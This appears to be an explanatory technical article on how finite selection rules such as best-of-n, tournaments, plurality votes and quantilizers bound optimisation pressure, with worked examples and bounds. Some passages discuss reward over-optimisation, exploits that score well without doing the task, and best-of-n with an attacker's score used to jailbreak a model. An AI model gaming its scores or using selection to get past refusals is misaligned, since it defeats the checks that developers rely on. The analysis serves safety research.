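# How finite selection rules limit optimisation pressure in search and training

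## What a finite selection rule is and what optimisation pressure means

Many methods of search and machine learning produce several candidates and keep the good ones. An evolutionary algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection, keeps a population of solutions and lets the better ones reproduce. A company may have its language model write sixteen answers to a question and show the user only the highest-scoring one. Developers also train models by sampling many responses and teaching the model to imitate the best.

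All these cases involve choosing one of a limited number of candidates after a limited number of comparisons. A finite selection rule is one that chooses under such limits. The limits restrict how far selection can shift the outcome from what the process would have produced without it. Optimisation pressure is the size of that shift. Researchers in evolutionary computation call it selection pressure.

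### Generator, pool, score and true quality

The generator produces the candidates. It can be a language model, a mutation operator that makes random changes to an existing solution, or a random sampler. The pool is the finite set of candidates from which the rule selects one, and n is its size. Work in different fields separates generation from selection. *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Whitacre, 2007) treats variation and selection as separate parts of an evolutionary algorithm. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) divides its method for answering questions into a generation stage and an aggregation stage. The reason for the separation is that selection adds nothing to the pool, so if all the candidates are wrong, every rule returns a wrong one.

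The score must also be distinguished from true quality. The score is the measured value a rule uses to compare candidates, while true quality is what the selector wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) includes this gap in its model of AI training. Human preferences follow an unobserved "gold" reward, and developers optimise a proxy fitted to a finite set of pairwise comparisons. If selection on a faulty score goes far enough, true quality can fall while the score keeps rising, which is known as over-optimisation.

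### Six rules applied to the same eight answers

Suppose a language model answers one maths problem eight times. The correct answer is 12. An automatic grader gives each candidate a score out of ten. A careful expert could judge each candidate's true quality, including its reasoning as well as its answer, but would be too expensive to hire. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Candidate | Final answer | Score | True quality | Pairwise wins out of 7 |
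|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 12 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| C | 12 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| D | 12 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| E | 15 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| F | 15 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| G | 10 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| H | 15 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Candidate A is a fluent argument for a wrong answer, and the grader overrates it. The last column comes from a judge, either a person or another language model, who compares two candidates at a time and picks one. The judge picks the better candidate in every pair except A with B and A with D, where it prefers A because A is more polished.

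**Best-of-n**, the simplest rule, draws n candidates and returns the one with the highest score. Here it returns A, whose true quality of 3 is below the pool's average of 4.25, so picking at random would have done better on average.

**Truncation** keeps the top fraction of the pool by score and gives each survivor an equal chance of being picked. With the fraction set at one half, A, B, C and D survive, and their average true quality is 6.75. A now has a one-in-four chance of being picked.

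A **tournament of size k** draws k candidates at random and selects the best. Goldberg and Deb's *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* describes the usual practice of repeating tournaments until there are enough parents for the next generation. With k = 3, one tournament might draw C, D and F, and C wins. The next might draw E, G and H, and E wins although half the population has a higher score. This doesn't require ranking the whole population. *Using Artificial Intelligence Models in System Identification* (2013) gives the example of game-playing strategies, which are hard to grade on an absolute scale but easy to play against each other.

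A **knockout** pairs the candidates at random, sends the winner of each pair through, and repeats until one is left. If the judge just read off the scores, A would always win, as in best-of-n. With the side-by-side judge, the winner depends heavily on the draw. If the first round pairs A with D, B with E, C with H and F with G, then D goes out, A beats B in the next round, and C beats A in the final. If the first round instead pairs A with D, B with C, E with F and G with H, the winner is E, which is wrong. D loses only to A, yet it wins slightly less than half of the knockouts across all possible draws.

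A **league** keeps every candidate in, matches each against several opponents, and selects the one with the highest average win rate. If every candidate meets every other, D wins six of its seven matches and is selected despite its one defeat. Chen and colleagues reduce the number of matches by giving each candidate a fixed number of randomly drawn opponents. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) describes a hybrid, a knockout in which a language model grades both answers in each match. An answer's final mark is its average over all the matches it played, so an answer eliminated in the first round is marked on a single match.

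The **plurality vote** returns the most frequent final answer, without using the scores or the judge. Language model researchers usually call this majority voting or self-consistency, although the winner needs no majority. In the example, 15 gets four votes, 12 gets three and 10 gets one, so the vote returns the wrong answer. More samples wouldn't necessarily help. Chen and colleagues point out that if a model gives the right answer 45% of the time and one particular wrong answer 46% of the time, the vote's chance of success goes to zero as the number of samples grows. In the example, however, 12 beats 15 by three votes to one if the vote is taken after truncation.

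Only the league selects D. This doesn't show that leagues are better in general, because the judge makes only two mistakes in this example, and two different mistakes could make D lose the league too. The rules disagree because they use different evidence. Best-of-n, truncation and tournaments use scores, knockouts and leagues use side-by-side judgments, and the vote uses only the answers.

### Four bounds that are easy to confuse

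People who call a selection rule "limited" may have any of four things in mind. Three of them are plain counts.

| Rule in the example | Pool size | Evaluations | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 8 | 8 scores | 1 |
| One tournament, k = 3 | 3 | 3 scores | 1 |
| Knockout | 8 | 7 comparisons | 3 |
| Full league | 8 | 28 comparisons | 1 |
| Plurality vote | 8 | 8 votes | 1 |

Pool size limits what the rule can return. In a single tournament, the pool is the k candidates drawn, even if the population contains thousands.

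The number of comparisons or votes is a separate limit, since a large pool is of little use if there are too few comparisons to examine it. A knockout among eight candidates takes seven comparisons. With only three, the knockout can include just four candidates, and the other four have no effect on the result. Aouad and colleagues prove something similar for preference data. A dataset of M comparisons involves at most 2M responses, and picking a response outside that set gains nothing on average. Their upper bound on the gain in true quality depends on how far training may shift the model's outputs and on the number of comparisons, and the tighter of these two limits determines the bound.

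It is a mistake to add together rounds that only narrow an existing pool and rounds that bring in new candidates. The three rounds of the knockout only narrow the pool, so the winner is still one of the original eight. Each generation of an evolutionary algorithm brings in new candidates descended from the last winners, so the effect of selection can build up. *Selection vs Control*, an essay on what counts as optimisation, makes the same distinction between a filter that runs once, which has limited power, and natural selection, which is much more powerful because it repeats.

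Pressure also depends on how reliable each comparison is. Goldberg and Deb analyse a two-way tournament in which the better candidate wins only with some fixed probability above one half. SAS's commercial statistics package lets users control pressure by changing the tournament size or, for tournaments of two, by setting a "best-player-wins" probability between 0.5 and 1, as described in its manual page *Controlling the Selection Process*. At 0.5 the choice is random, so there is no pressure.

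Extra comparisons can sometimes make up for a judge's poor reliability. Chen and colleagues have the judge compare each pair K times and take the majority verdict. A judge who is right 60% of the time, with independent errors, is right about 68% of the time after five comparisons. But repetition amplifies a consistent bias. If the judge prefers A to D in 70% of readings, the majority of five readings favours A in about 84% of cases. This is why the guarantee they prove for the knockout requires the judge to do better than chance on every pair of a correct and an incorrect candidate. The judge fails that condition on A against B and on A against D.

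Whether a comparison is reliable also depends on what "better" means. For Goldberg and Deb, the better candidate is the one with the higher score, while for Chen and colleagues it is the correct one. A comparison that is perfectly reliable about scores can still pick A over D every time.

### An archive, and a tournament as large as the population

Some search programs keep an archive of the best candidate found so far. The archive may hold only one entry at a time, but the pool includes every candidate that has competed for that place. Suppose a language model writes eight new answers every day and the program keeps whichever has the highest score to date. After ten days, the archive holds the best of eighty. An archive is therefore a finite selection rule at any given date, but its n is not fixed, and the bound grows for as long as the program runs.

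In evolutionary algorithms, this is called elitism. In Whitacre's framework, each parent can compete only until it reaches a maximum age, and elitism removes that limit for the best individual. The SAS manual recommends elitism on the ground that it guarantees the best solution, meaning the best by score, is never lost. In the example, the archive would keep A until something scored above 9, even if the search found many better answers that scored 9 or lower.

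The other awkward case is a tournament with k equal to the population size. *Using Artificial Intelligence Models in System Identification* says that selection pressure is at its maximum here. That is right if candidates are drawn without replacement, because the tournament then includes the whole population and A always wins. *Runtime Analysis of Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation* (2022) notes that the sample likewise becomes the whole population in a variant where each new candidate competes against the most similar member of a random sample. When k equals the population size, the limit on tournament size no longer has any effect and the rule becomes best-of-n with the population as its pool, though the population size is still a limit.

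But the standard tournament, as Xie and Zhang define it in *Tuning Selection Pressure in Tournament Selection*, draws with replacement. Eight draws from eight candidates then produce about five different ones on average, and A is missing from roughly 34% of tournaments. Doubling k to 16 reduces that to 12%. The chance of missing A never reaches zero, so no tournament size removes the bound, and pressure keeps rising even when k exceeds the population size. Some researchers regard this randomness in who gets drawn as a defect. Xie and Zhang describe a fix by Sokolov and Whitley, who compare two shuffled copies of the population pair by pair, which guarantees every individual at least one contest.

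### Ways to measure the pressure

All the common measures of optimisation pressure need a baseline, which is the set of outcomes that would have occurred without selection. The post *Towards Measures of Optimisation* compares several proposals that measure different things, and it describes each one relative to a default distribution of outcomes.

One can measure optimisation pressure by the change in probabilities. If a single tournament draws two of the eight candidates with replacement, A's chance of winning rises from 12.5% to about 23%, and H's falls to under 2%. The KL divergence combines all such changes into one number that measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Aouad and colleagues treat a cap on this number as a cap on optimisation pressure. However, the same KL divergence can correspond to different amounts of progress in different methods. *Scaling Laws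 for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports experiments in which reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, needed more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the output and to over-optimise it.

Breeders and biologists would look at the rise in the average score, which is called selection intensity when measured in standard deviations. The eight candidates average 5.5. The two-way tournament raises the expected score to 6.8, truncation to one half raises it to 7.5, and best-of-8 raises it to 9. Across the same sequence, true quality rises from 4.25 to 5.4 and then 6.75, but falls to 3 under best-of-8.

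A third approach uses information. *Measuring Optimization Power* takes the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved and counts one bit for each halving needed to reach that share. If the eight candidates are the possible outcomes, choosing the top one is worth three bits. The result depends on the ranking used. A ranks first by score but fifth by true quality, so choosing it is worth three bits by score and only 0.7 bits by true quality. A commenter on the essay objected that the measure ignores the number of trials behind a result. A related measure, the branching factor, does account for the procedure. It is the number of different results that one selection step can report to the search. A comparison of two candidates has a branching factor of two, so it gives the search at most one bit.

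When selection repeats, researchers often measure its pressure by takeover time, the number of generations it takes copies of the best candidate to fill the population when selection acts alone. A shorter time means stronger pressure. Goldberg and Deb use it to compare several selection schemes. The measure assumes that no new candidates enter the population, but real searches do add them. Xie and Zhang object that a single static figure does not show how selection behaves from one generation to the next. *Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (2013) cites researchers who modelled takeover times in detail and concluded that they were not enough for choosing a selection scheme.

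## How much one selection from a fixed pool can change

The change in an outcome's probability is the easiest measure of optimisation pressure to bound. A selection rule can only return an outcome that is in the pool, however good its scores are, and a small pool usually doesn't contain a particular rare outcome.

### The probability-ratio cap

Suppose a generator produces some outcome with probability p, and a rule picks one of n independent draws. All n draws miss the outcome with probability (1 − p)^n, so the outcome appears in the pool with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, and no rule can return it more often than that.

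If an outcome has probability p on each draw, the chance that at least one of n draws produces it is at most np, the sum of the separate chances. Choosing one of the n draws can therefore make an outcome at most n times as likely as it was on a single draw, a limit called the probability-ratio cap.

Suppose a language model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts. A pool of eight attempts contains a correct answer with probability 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34%, while the simpler bound gives 40%. Even a perfect judge would therefore return a correct answer only about 34% of the time. This probability is called the pool's coverage, and researchers also measure it directly on language models.

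The proof assumes nothing about how the rule chooses, so it covers best-of-n, tournaments, knockouts, plurality votes and even a rule designed to find the worst candidate. It also covers groups of outcomes, such as all programs with a security flaw, if p is their combined probability. The cap also holds for softened best-of-n, which picks from the pool at random but gives higher-scoring candidates better odds. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) study this rule in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*.

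The cap limits only how much selection can increase an output's probability. Suppose the generator tosses a fair coin and heads has the higher score. Best-of-10 returns tails only when all ten tosses are tails, so the probability of tails falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 1,024, while the probability of heads less than doubles.

### Costs and KL divergence

Suppose every outcome has a harm score of zero or more, whether or not the selection rule uses it. The expected harm is the sum of each outcome's score times its probability. Selecting one outcome from a pool of n multiplies each probability by at most n, so it multiplies the expected harm by at most n. If a model's answers cause £2 of damage on average, answers picked from pools of 16 cause at most £32 on average, even if the person picking them wants to cause damage.

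The costs must not be negative, because otherwise gains could cancel out losses in the average. For example, a generator might gain £100 half the time and lose £100 the other half. Its average cost is zero, so the bound of 16 times the average is also zero, but a rule that picks losses would lose £100 almost every time. Counting only the losses gives an average of £50 and a bound of £800, which is true but useless because no outcome loses more than £100. The bound is informative only when the generator rarely produces costly outcomes by itself.

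The cap also limits the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new distribution, of the logarithm of each outcome's new probability divided by its old one. Each ratio is at most n, so the KL divergence is at most log n.

The KL divergence that best-of-n can produce grows at most logarithmically with n, so large shifts need enormous pools. In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) compare best-of-n with the distribution that gives the highest expected score for a fixed KL divergence per token, the unit of text a language model writes at each step. They let n grow exponentially with the length of the text so that the two match on long texts. At 0.1 nats per token, a 500-token text needs 50 nats, and best-of-n needs at least e^50 draws, or about 5 × 10^21, to reach that.

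### The exact figures for best-of-n

For best-of-n, the KL divergence has an exact formula when no two outcomes have the same score. We can replace each score with its percentile u, the share of the generator's outcomes that score lower. The percentile of a single draw is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. All n percentiles fall below u with probability u^n, so the percentile of the best draw has density n·u^(n−1).

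This density is also the ratio of new to old probability for an outcome at percentile u. It equals n at the top and falls quickly as u decreases. Only outcomes in the top 23% by score become more likely when n = 10, and only those in the top 0.7% when n = 1,000.

The logarithm of the ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u. Under the new distribution, log u averages −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. For large n, this is about one nat below the general bound.

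*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is only an upper bound when the generator has a finite set of possible outputs. Researchers working on language models had long used it as if it were always exact. The paper's counterexample is the fair coin. With 16 tosses, the formula gives 1.84 nats, but the true figure is 0.69. However many tosses there are, the true figure never exceeds log 2, because selection can do no more than make heads certain.

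The formula is inaccurate when the pool is likely to contain duplicates. Beirami and colleagues prove that the error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the generator's most likely output. The error is usually small for long answers, because they rarely repeat word for word. But when the researchers asked Gemma 9B, a Google language model, for the capital of France, the formula's result was already well above the true value at about 20 draws.

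The true KL divergence can level off and then rise again as the pool grows, so a larger pool may still have an effect after a plateau. In another of their examples, a generator has five possible outputs, and the best one has a probability of one in 10,000. The KL divergence stops growing early, then climbs again at around 10,000 draws, when the best output starts to appear in the pool.

The bound of log n − (n − 1)/n applies to any rule that selects one of n independent draws. Under any such rule, a group of outcomes with original probability p has at most a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of containing the selected outcome. Best-of-n without ties reaches this cap for every top slice of the ranking, so no other rule can concentrate probability more or have a larger KL divergence.

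The win rate is the chance that best-of-n beats a single fresh draw. Suppose there are n + 1 candidates, with n given to best-of-n and one kept as the opponent. If there are no ties, each candidate is equally likely to be the best, so the opponent wins with probability 1/(n + 1) and best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1). Beirami and colleagues prove that n/(n + 1) is an upper bound when ties are possible and count as half a win. With the fair coin, the win rate never exceeds 75%.

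The results above concern win rates measured by the score. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) points out that best-of-n can reach a win rate of n/(n + 1) on a faulty score while losing a great deal of true quality.

### Why returns diminish

The increase in the score itself depends on how the generator's scores are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution, the expected score of the best draw, measured in standard deviations above the generator's mean, depends only on n. The last column of this table gives this value, which is the selection intensity of best-of-n. The KL and win-rate columns assume no ties.

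| Pool size n | General KL bound, log n | KL of best-of-n | Win rate | Expected maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 1.77 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 3.62 | 99.0% | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 3.24 |

The second draw raises the expected score by 0.56 standard deviations, while the 900 draws that expand a pool from 100 to 1,000 together add only 0.73. It takes about 4 draws to reach an expected score one standard deviation above the mean, about 27 to reach two, about 440 to reach three and about 18,000 to reach four.

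A new draw changes the result only if it beats all the earlier ones. The nth draw does so with probability 1/n, so the hundredth has a 1% chance. When a new draw does beat the rest, the improvement is usually small, because high scores become rare very quickly in a normal distribution.

The gain depends on how scores are distributed. If they are spread evenly over a fixed range, best-of-100 gains 1.70 standard deviations, and no pool can gain more than 1.73. If they follow an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail, best-of-100 gains 4.19. For any distribution with a finite standard deviation, the gain is at most (n − 1)/√(2n − 1) standard deviations, or about 7.0 for n = 100. This limit follows from applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality with the density n·u^(n−1). A few extremely high scores can therefore make the gain from a large pool much greater than the table shows.

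Aminian and colleagues show that when rewards lie between zero and a known maximum, the average reward can rise by at most that maximum times the square root of half the KL divergence. For best-of-4, this bound allows a gain of 56% of the maximum, while a direct calculation shows that the gain can't exceed 47%. From best-of-20 onwards, the bound is larger than the maximum reward, so it is no longer useful.

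### Quantilization

With best-of-n, drawing more candidates also raises the cap. In a paper presented at a 2016 workshop, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, proposed a rule that sets the cap separately from the number of candidates. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her paper.

A quantilizer ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution. The base distribution serves as the generator, and might weight actions by how likely a person would be to take them. Each action in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely, and the probability of every other action drops to zero. The ratio cap is therefore 1/q, and the argument about costs still applies. A 0.1-quantilizer, which picks from the top 10%, has an expected cost of at most 10 times that of the base distribution,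 and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

Quantilization aims to stay near behaviour that people already understand. In MIRI's example, an AI system tasked with curing cancer could lower cancer rates by increasing the rate of another fatal disease. If that strategy is rare in the base distribution, a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it, even if its expected utility is high. The essay *when to use quantilization* supports relying on human behaviour in this way because a teacher may forget to include some possible failures in a reward function, but is less likely to leave out mistakes that the teacher often makes.

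One way to build a quantilizer is to keep drawing from the generator until a candidate reaches a score threshold. Beirami and colleagues call this rewind-and-repeat. If a share q of the generator's outcomes reaches the threshold, the method takes 1/q draws on average. They show that its KL divergence is log(1/q) and its win rate is 1 − q/2.

Another way is to draw N candidates and pick one at random from the N/M with the highest scores, as Sriraman and Block (2026) do in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. However large N becomes, no outcome is more than M times as likely as in a single draw, because each candidate has at most an M/N chance of being picked. This is the truncation rule from the example of the eight answers, where keeping four gives a cap of 2. Picking at random from the top 100 of 1,000 candidates has a cap of 10, while best-of-1,000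 has a cap of 1,000.

Best-of-10 and a 0.1-quantilizer have the same cap but select differently. This table compares them, again assuming normal scores and no ties, and adds a weaker quantilizer with the same KL divergence as best-of-10.

| Rule | Ratio cap | KL divergence | Win rate | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 1.40 | 90.9% | 1.54 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10 | 2.30 | 95.0% | 1.75 |
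| Quantilizer, q = 0.246 | 4.1 | 1.40 | 87.7% | 1.28 |

For a given ratio cap, the quantilizer gets the highest possible expected score, because it gives the best outcomes as much probability as the cap allows. For a given KL divergence, best-of-n does better than the quantilizer. Beirami and colleagues found the same in their worked examples, where best-of-n had a higher win rate than rewind-and-repeat and came close to the best possible.

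For rare disasters, the ratio cap is the more useful limit. KL divergence is an average, so it can stay modest even when the probability of one unlikely outcome rises enormously. A KL limit of 1.40 nats alone would allow the probability of a one-in-a-million outcome to rise to about 13%. A ratio cap of 10 keeps it at or below one in 100,000.

MIRI acknowledges that quantilization has weaknesses. It depends heavily on the base distribution, and Taylor shows that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. They also do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. The base distribution then already has a high expected harm, even if its gains offset it, so a bound of 10 times that harm gives little protection.

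### Rare bad outcomes

The protection a finite pool gives depends on how rare the bad outcome was before selection. This table shows the highest probability with which any selection rule could return that outcome.

| Probability in one draw | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
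| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |

With a pool of 1,000, an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance per draw has at most a 0.1% chance of being selected, but an outcome with a one-in-a-thousand chance can reach 63%. The cap gives strong protection when np is far below one and almost none when np is well above one. If the pool can grow without limit, there is no fixed cap. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes a similar point about exploits, which are outputs that get a high score without doing the task. Whether best-of-n finds a rare exploit depends on the exploit's original probability and the number of draws.

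Best-of-n reaches the figures in the table only if the bad outcome outscores every other candidate whenever it appears. If its score is mediocre, a large pool makes it less likely than it would be without selection. But an attacker can choose a score that favours the bad outcome, and Beirami and colleagues note that best-of-n with such a score can "jailbreak" a model, getting it to produce content it would normally refuse.

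Even 0.1% may be too high for a system that runs often. Over a million runs, an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance per draw would occur about once without selection, and up to 1,000 times if each run selects from a pool of 1,000.

It is also hard to show that an outcome is rare enough. If a developer examines 10,000 outputs and finds no bad ones, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the probability of a bad output is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, bad outputs could still make up 26% of the results selected from pools of 1,000.

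### What the bounds assume

The exact expression 1 − (1 − p)^n requires independent draws, but the simpler cap of np holds whenever each draw, taken alone, produces the outcome with probability p. If every draw copies the first, the pool contains the outcome with probability p and selection changes nothing. Drawing without replacement can make selection change more than it would with independent draws. Choosing the top candidate from a population of eight after drawing all eight gives a KL divergence of log 8, or 2.08 nats, while the formula for independent draws gives 1.20.

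The generator must also stay fixed. If a language model reads its earlier attempts before writing the next one, the probability of a given output may change greatly between attempts. A bad output that had a one-in-a-million chance on the first attempt could become common by the tenth. The same can happen when someone rewrites the prompt after each failure. The bounds also don't cover a model that reads the whole pool and writes a new answer, because that answer may not be one of the candidates.

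The bounds cover only one selection, and their caps can multiply when selection repeats, even within a single answer. In blockwise best-of-n, a language model writes several versions of the next piece of text, keeps the best, and continues from there. Beirami and colleagues report that this generally achieves a similar balance between reward and KL divergence to ordinary best-of-n, with a pool about one-tenth the size. If an answer has ten pieces and the model chooses each from four versions, the cap for the whole answer is 4^10, or about a million, although the model writes only 40 pieces.

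## How a limited number of comparisons slows a search

The probability-ratio cap applies to a single selection, so it doesn't limit a whole search that repeatedly generates new candidates from the previous winners. But if comparisons are the search's only source of information about its candidates, each one provides a single yes-or-no result, and the search needs enough results to distinguish the right answer from all the others.

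Teytaud and Gelly (2006), in *General lower bounds for evolutionary algorithms*, formalised this by proving a theorem about the minimum number of comparisons any such search needs.

### The entropy theorem

Suppose the best solution, called the optimum, is equally likely to be in any of N places. An algorithm has to name the right place after m comparisons.

Suppose someone writes down m comparison results before seeing the problem and gives them to the algorithm. These results contain no information about the optimum, so the algorithm's answer is right with probability 1/N. There are 2^m possible lists of results. In a real run the results depend on the problem, but they always match one of these lists, and the algorithm gives the same answer as it would if that list had been written in advance. Its chance of being right is therefore at most the sum of its chances over all the lists, which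 is 2^m/N.

To be right with probability s, the algorithm needs 2^m/N to be at least s. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

m ≥ log₂ N + log₂ s.

If the optimum could be in any of a million places, the algorithm needs about 20 comparisons to find it with probability close to one. Random choices don't help, because the algorithm makes them without knowing where the optimum is.

In some algorithms, each round has more than two possible results. If each round has K possible results (a branching factor of K), T rounds can produce at most K^T lists. The same argument then gives T ≥ (log N + log s)/log K, or roughly log N/log K when s is close to one.

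The theorem holds even if the algorithm has unlimited memory and computing time, and it holds for any method of creating candidates. It covers evolutionary algorithms and older methods that only compare scores, such as Hooke and Jeeves's pattern search and the Nelder–Mead simplex method. It doesn't cover gradient descent, which uses the slope of the score. A slope is a real number, so it can take infinitely many values and K has no limit.

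### A search in ten dimensions

A continuous space contains infinitely many points, so success has to mean locating the optimum to within some tolerance. Suppose a machine has ten settings, each between 0 and 1, and the algorithm must name a ten-dimensional cube with sides of 0.001 that contains the optimum. Such a cube takes up 10^−30 of the space, so the problem is equivalent to finding one place among 10^30. The base-2 logarithm of 10^30 is 99.7. If the algorithm only has to succeed half the time, the requirement falls by one to 98.7, so it needs at least 99 comparisons.

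The success probability has little effect on the number of comparisons required. A 99% chance of success requires 100, and even a one-in-a-thousand chance requires 90.

The number of dimensions matters much more. At best, one comparison halves the volume in which the optimum could lie. Halving the range of every setting takes ten of these halvings in ten dimensions and a hundred in a hundred dimensions. The average comparison can therefore, at best, multiply the ranges by 2^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions. This is 0.933 in ten dimensions and 0.993 in a hundred. When the error shrinks by a constant factor per step, optimisation researchers call it linear convergence, and Teytaud and Gelly showed that no comparison-based search can do better than this per comparison.

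An algorithm can reach the bound if the score is easy enough. Teytaud and Fournier (2008), in *Lower bounds for evolution strategies using VC-dimension*, describe one for the sphere function, a standard test problem in which a candidate's score depends only on its distance from the optimum. For each setting, the algorithm compares two candidates at equal distances on either side of the centre of the current range. The better one lies in the half that contains the optimum. In ten dimensions, a round takes 20 evaluations and ten comparisons, and halves every range. After ten rounds, each range is 1/1,024 of its original width and the algorithm is certain to succeed. It has used 100 comparisons, which is the theorem's minimum for certain success.

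### Why larger pools save so little time

Suppose instead that each round creates a pool of n candidates and reports only which one is best. Each round then has n possible results, so K = n. This table gives the theorem's minimum for the same ten-dimensional problem, with a success probability of one half.

| Pool size per round | Bits per round | Minimum rounds | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 99 | 198 |
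| 8 | 3 | 33 | 264 |
| 64 | 6 | 17 | 1,088 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 10 | 10,240 |

A pool of 64 requires eight times as many evaluations per round as a pool of 8 but gives only twice as much information, so the search takes about half as many rounds and four times as many evaluations in total.

This is why running evaluations in parallel gives only a logarithmic speed-up. A company with 64 computers could evaluate the whole pool at once and finish in 17 rounds instead of 33. It would need 4,096 computers to get down to nine, because halving the number of rounds means squaring the size of the pool. *Lower Bounds for Evolution Strategies* reports that researchers have since used bounds of this kind to design better parallel algorithms.

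Reporting only the winner also wastes comparisons. Finding the best of eight candidates takes seven comparisons, but the search receives only three bits because the rule discards the information about the losers. Over 33 rounds, that comes to 231 comparisons, although 99 might have been enough.

Real searches usually need more rounds than the table shows, because a round gives the full log₂ K bits only if all its results are equally likely, and they often aren't. In *Information Utilization Ratio in Heuristic Optimization Algorithms*, Li and Tan (2018) calculate how much information several algorithms use, treating the scores as independent draws from one distribution. One of them, Luus–Jaakola, compares each new candidate with the best one so far. By the hundredth candidate, the new one almost always loses, so the comparison gives only about 0.08 bits on average. Comparisons that sometimes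 pick the wrong candidate, as those made by language models do, also give less than a full bit.

### When several candidates survive

Many evolutionary algorithms keep several candidates from each pool. Keeping the best four of eight gives 70 possible sets of survivors, or 6.1 bits, about twice as much as keeping only the winner. If half of a large pool of n candidates survives, the number of possible sets is close to 2^n, so each candidate could contribute almost one bit. By this count, doubling the pool could almost halve the number of rounds.

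Teytaud and Fournier show that this can't continue for large pools if the score is reasonably simple, because most of the 2^n sets could never be the survivors. On the sphere function, for example, the survivors are the candidates closest to the optimum, so some ball must contain all of them and no other candidates. If two candidates lie close together and far from the rest, one will rarely survive without the other.

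Teytaud and Fournier count the sets that remain possible using the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of complexity from learning theory. A family of shapes shatters a group of points if, for every subset of the points, some shape in the family contains that subset and no other point of the group. The VC-dimension V of a family is the size of the largest group it can shatter. Discs in the plane can shatter the three corners of a triangle, but not the four corners of a square, because any disc that contains two opposite corners also contains at least one of the others. Discs can't shatter any other group of four points either, so their VC-dimension is 3.

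The relevant shapes are the level sets of the score, each of which contains every solution better than some threshold. For the sphere function in d dimensions, the level sets are balls, and their VC-dimension V is d + 1. If the level sets are ellipsoids, V can be as high as d + d(d + 1)/2, which is 65 in ten dimensions.

Sauer's lemma then limits the number of possible sets of survivors from n candidates to n^V, so a round gives at most V log₂ n bits. Suppose 500 of 1,000 candidates survive on the ten-dimensional sphere function. If any 500 candidates could be the survivors, a round could give about 995 bits, but the VC bound limits it to 110. Doubling both the candidates and the survivors would double the 995 bits but raise the VC bound only to 121. The speed-up from a very large pool is therefore logarithmic even when many candidates survive.

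The refinement helps only when the pool is large compared with V. With eight candidates and V = 11, it allows 8^11 sets of survivors, which is useless because only 70 sets are possible.

### Full rankings and score values

An algorithm can learn more from the same evaluations if it uses the order of the candidates. Li and Tan contrast an ordinary evolution strategy, which uses only which candidates survived, with CMA-ES, a widely used method that also uses the survivors' ranks. This table applies the entropy theorem to four ways of reporting the results for a pool of eight candidates, on the same ten-dimensional problem.

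| What the search learns from each pool | Possible results | Bits | Minimum rounds | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best candidate | 8 | 3.0 | 33 | 264 |
| The best four, unordered | 70 | 6.1 | 17 | 136 |
| The best four, in order | 1,680 | 10.7 | 10 | 80 |
| The full ranking | 40,320 | 15.3 | 7 | 56 |

Ranking saves evaluations but doesn't avoid the limit on comparisons. Sorting eight candidates takes at least 16 comparisons in the worst case, so seven rounds could take 112. Ranking is still worthwhile for an engineer whose evaluations are crash simulations lasting several hours each, because comparing two finished results takes almost no time.

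The saving can be larger if the algorithm ranks each new candidate against every earlier one. The twentieth candidate can take any of 20 ranks, and the hundredth any of 100, so later evaluations can give more information than earlier ones. Twenty-eight candidates have too few possible orders for a search that only compares scores to solve the ten-dimensional problem half the time, but 29 have enough, so such a search needs at least 29 evaluations.

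Whether an algorithm can get near 29 depends on the score. Teytaud and Gelly construct a score for which ranking works extremely well. Their algorithm ranks the corners of a simplex, the equivalent of a triangle in higher dimensions. In ten dimensions a simplex has 11 corners, which can be ranked in about 40 million orders, each corresponding to a different piece of the simplex. Four rounds, or 44 evaluations, shrink the remaining volume by a factor of more than 10^30. They also construct a case in which the error shrinks faster than linearly with the number of evaluations, but they describe that algorithm as purely theoretical.

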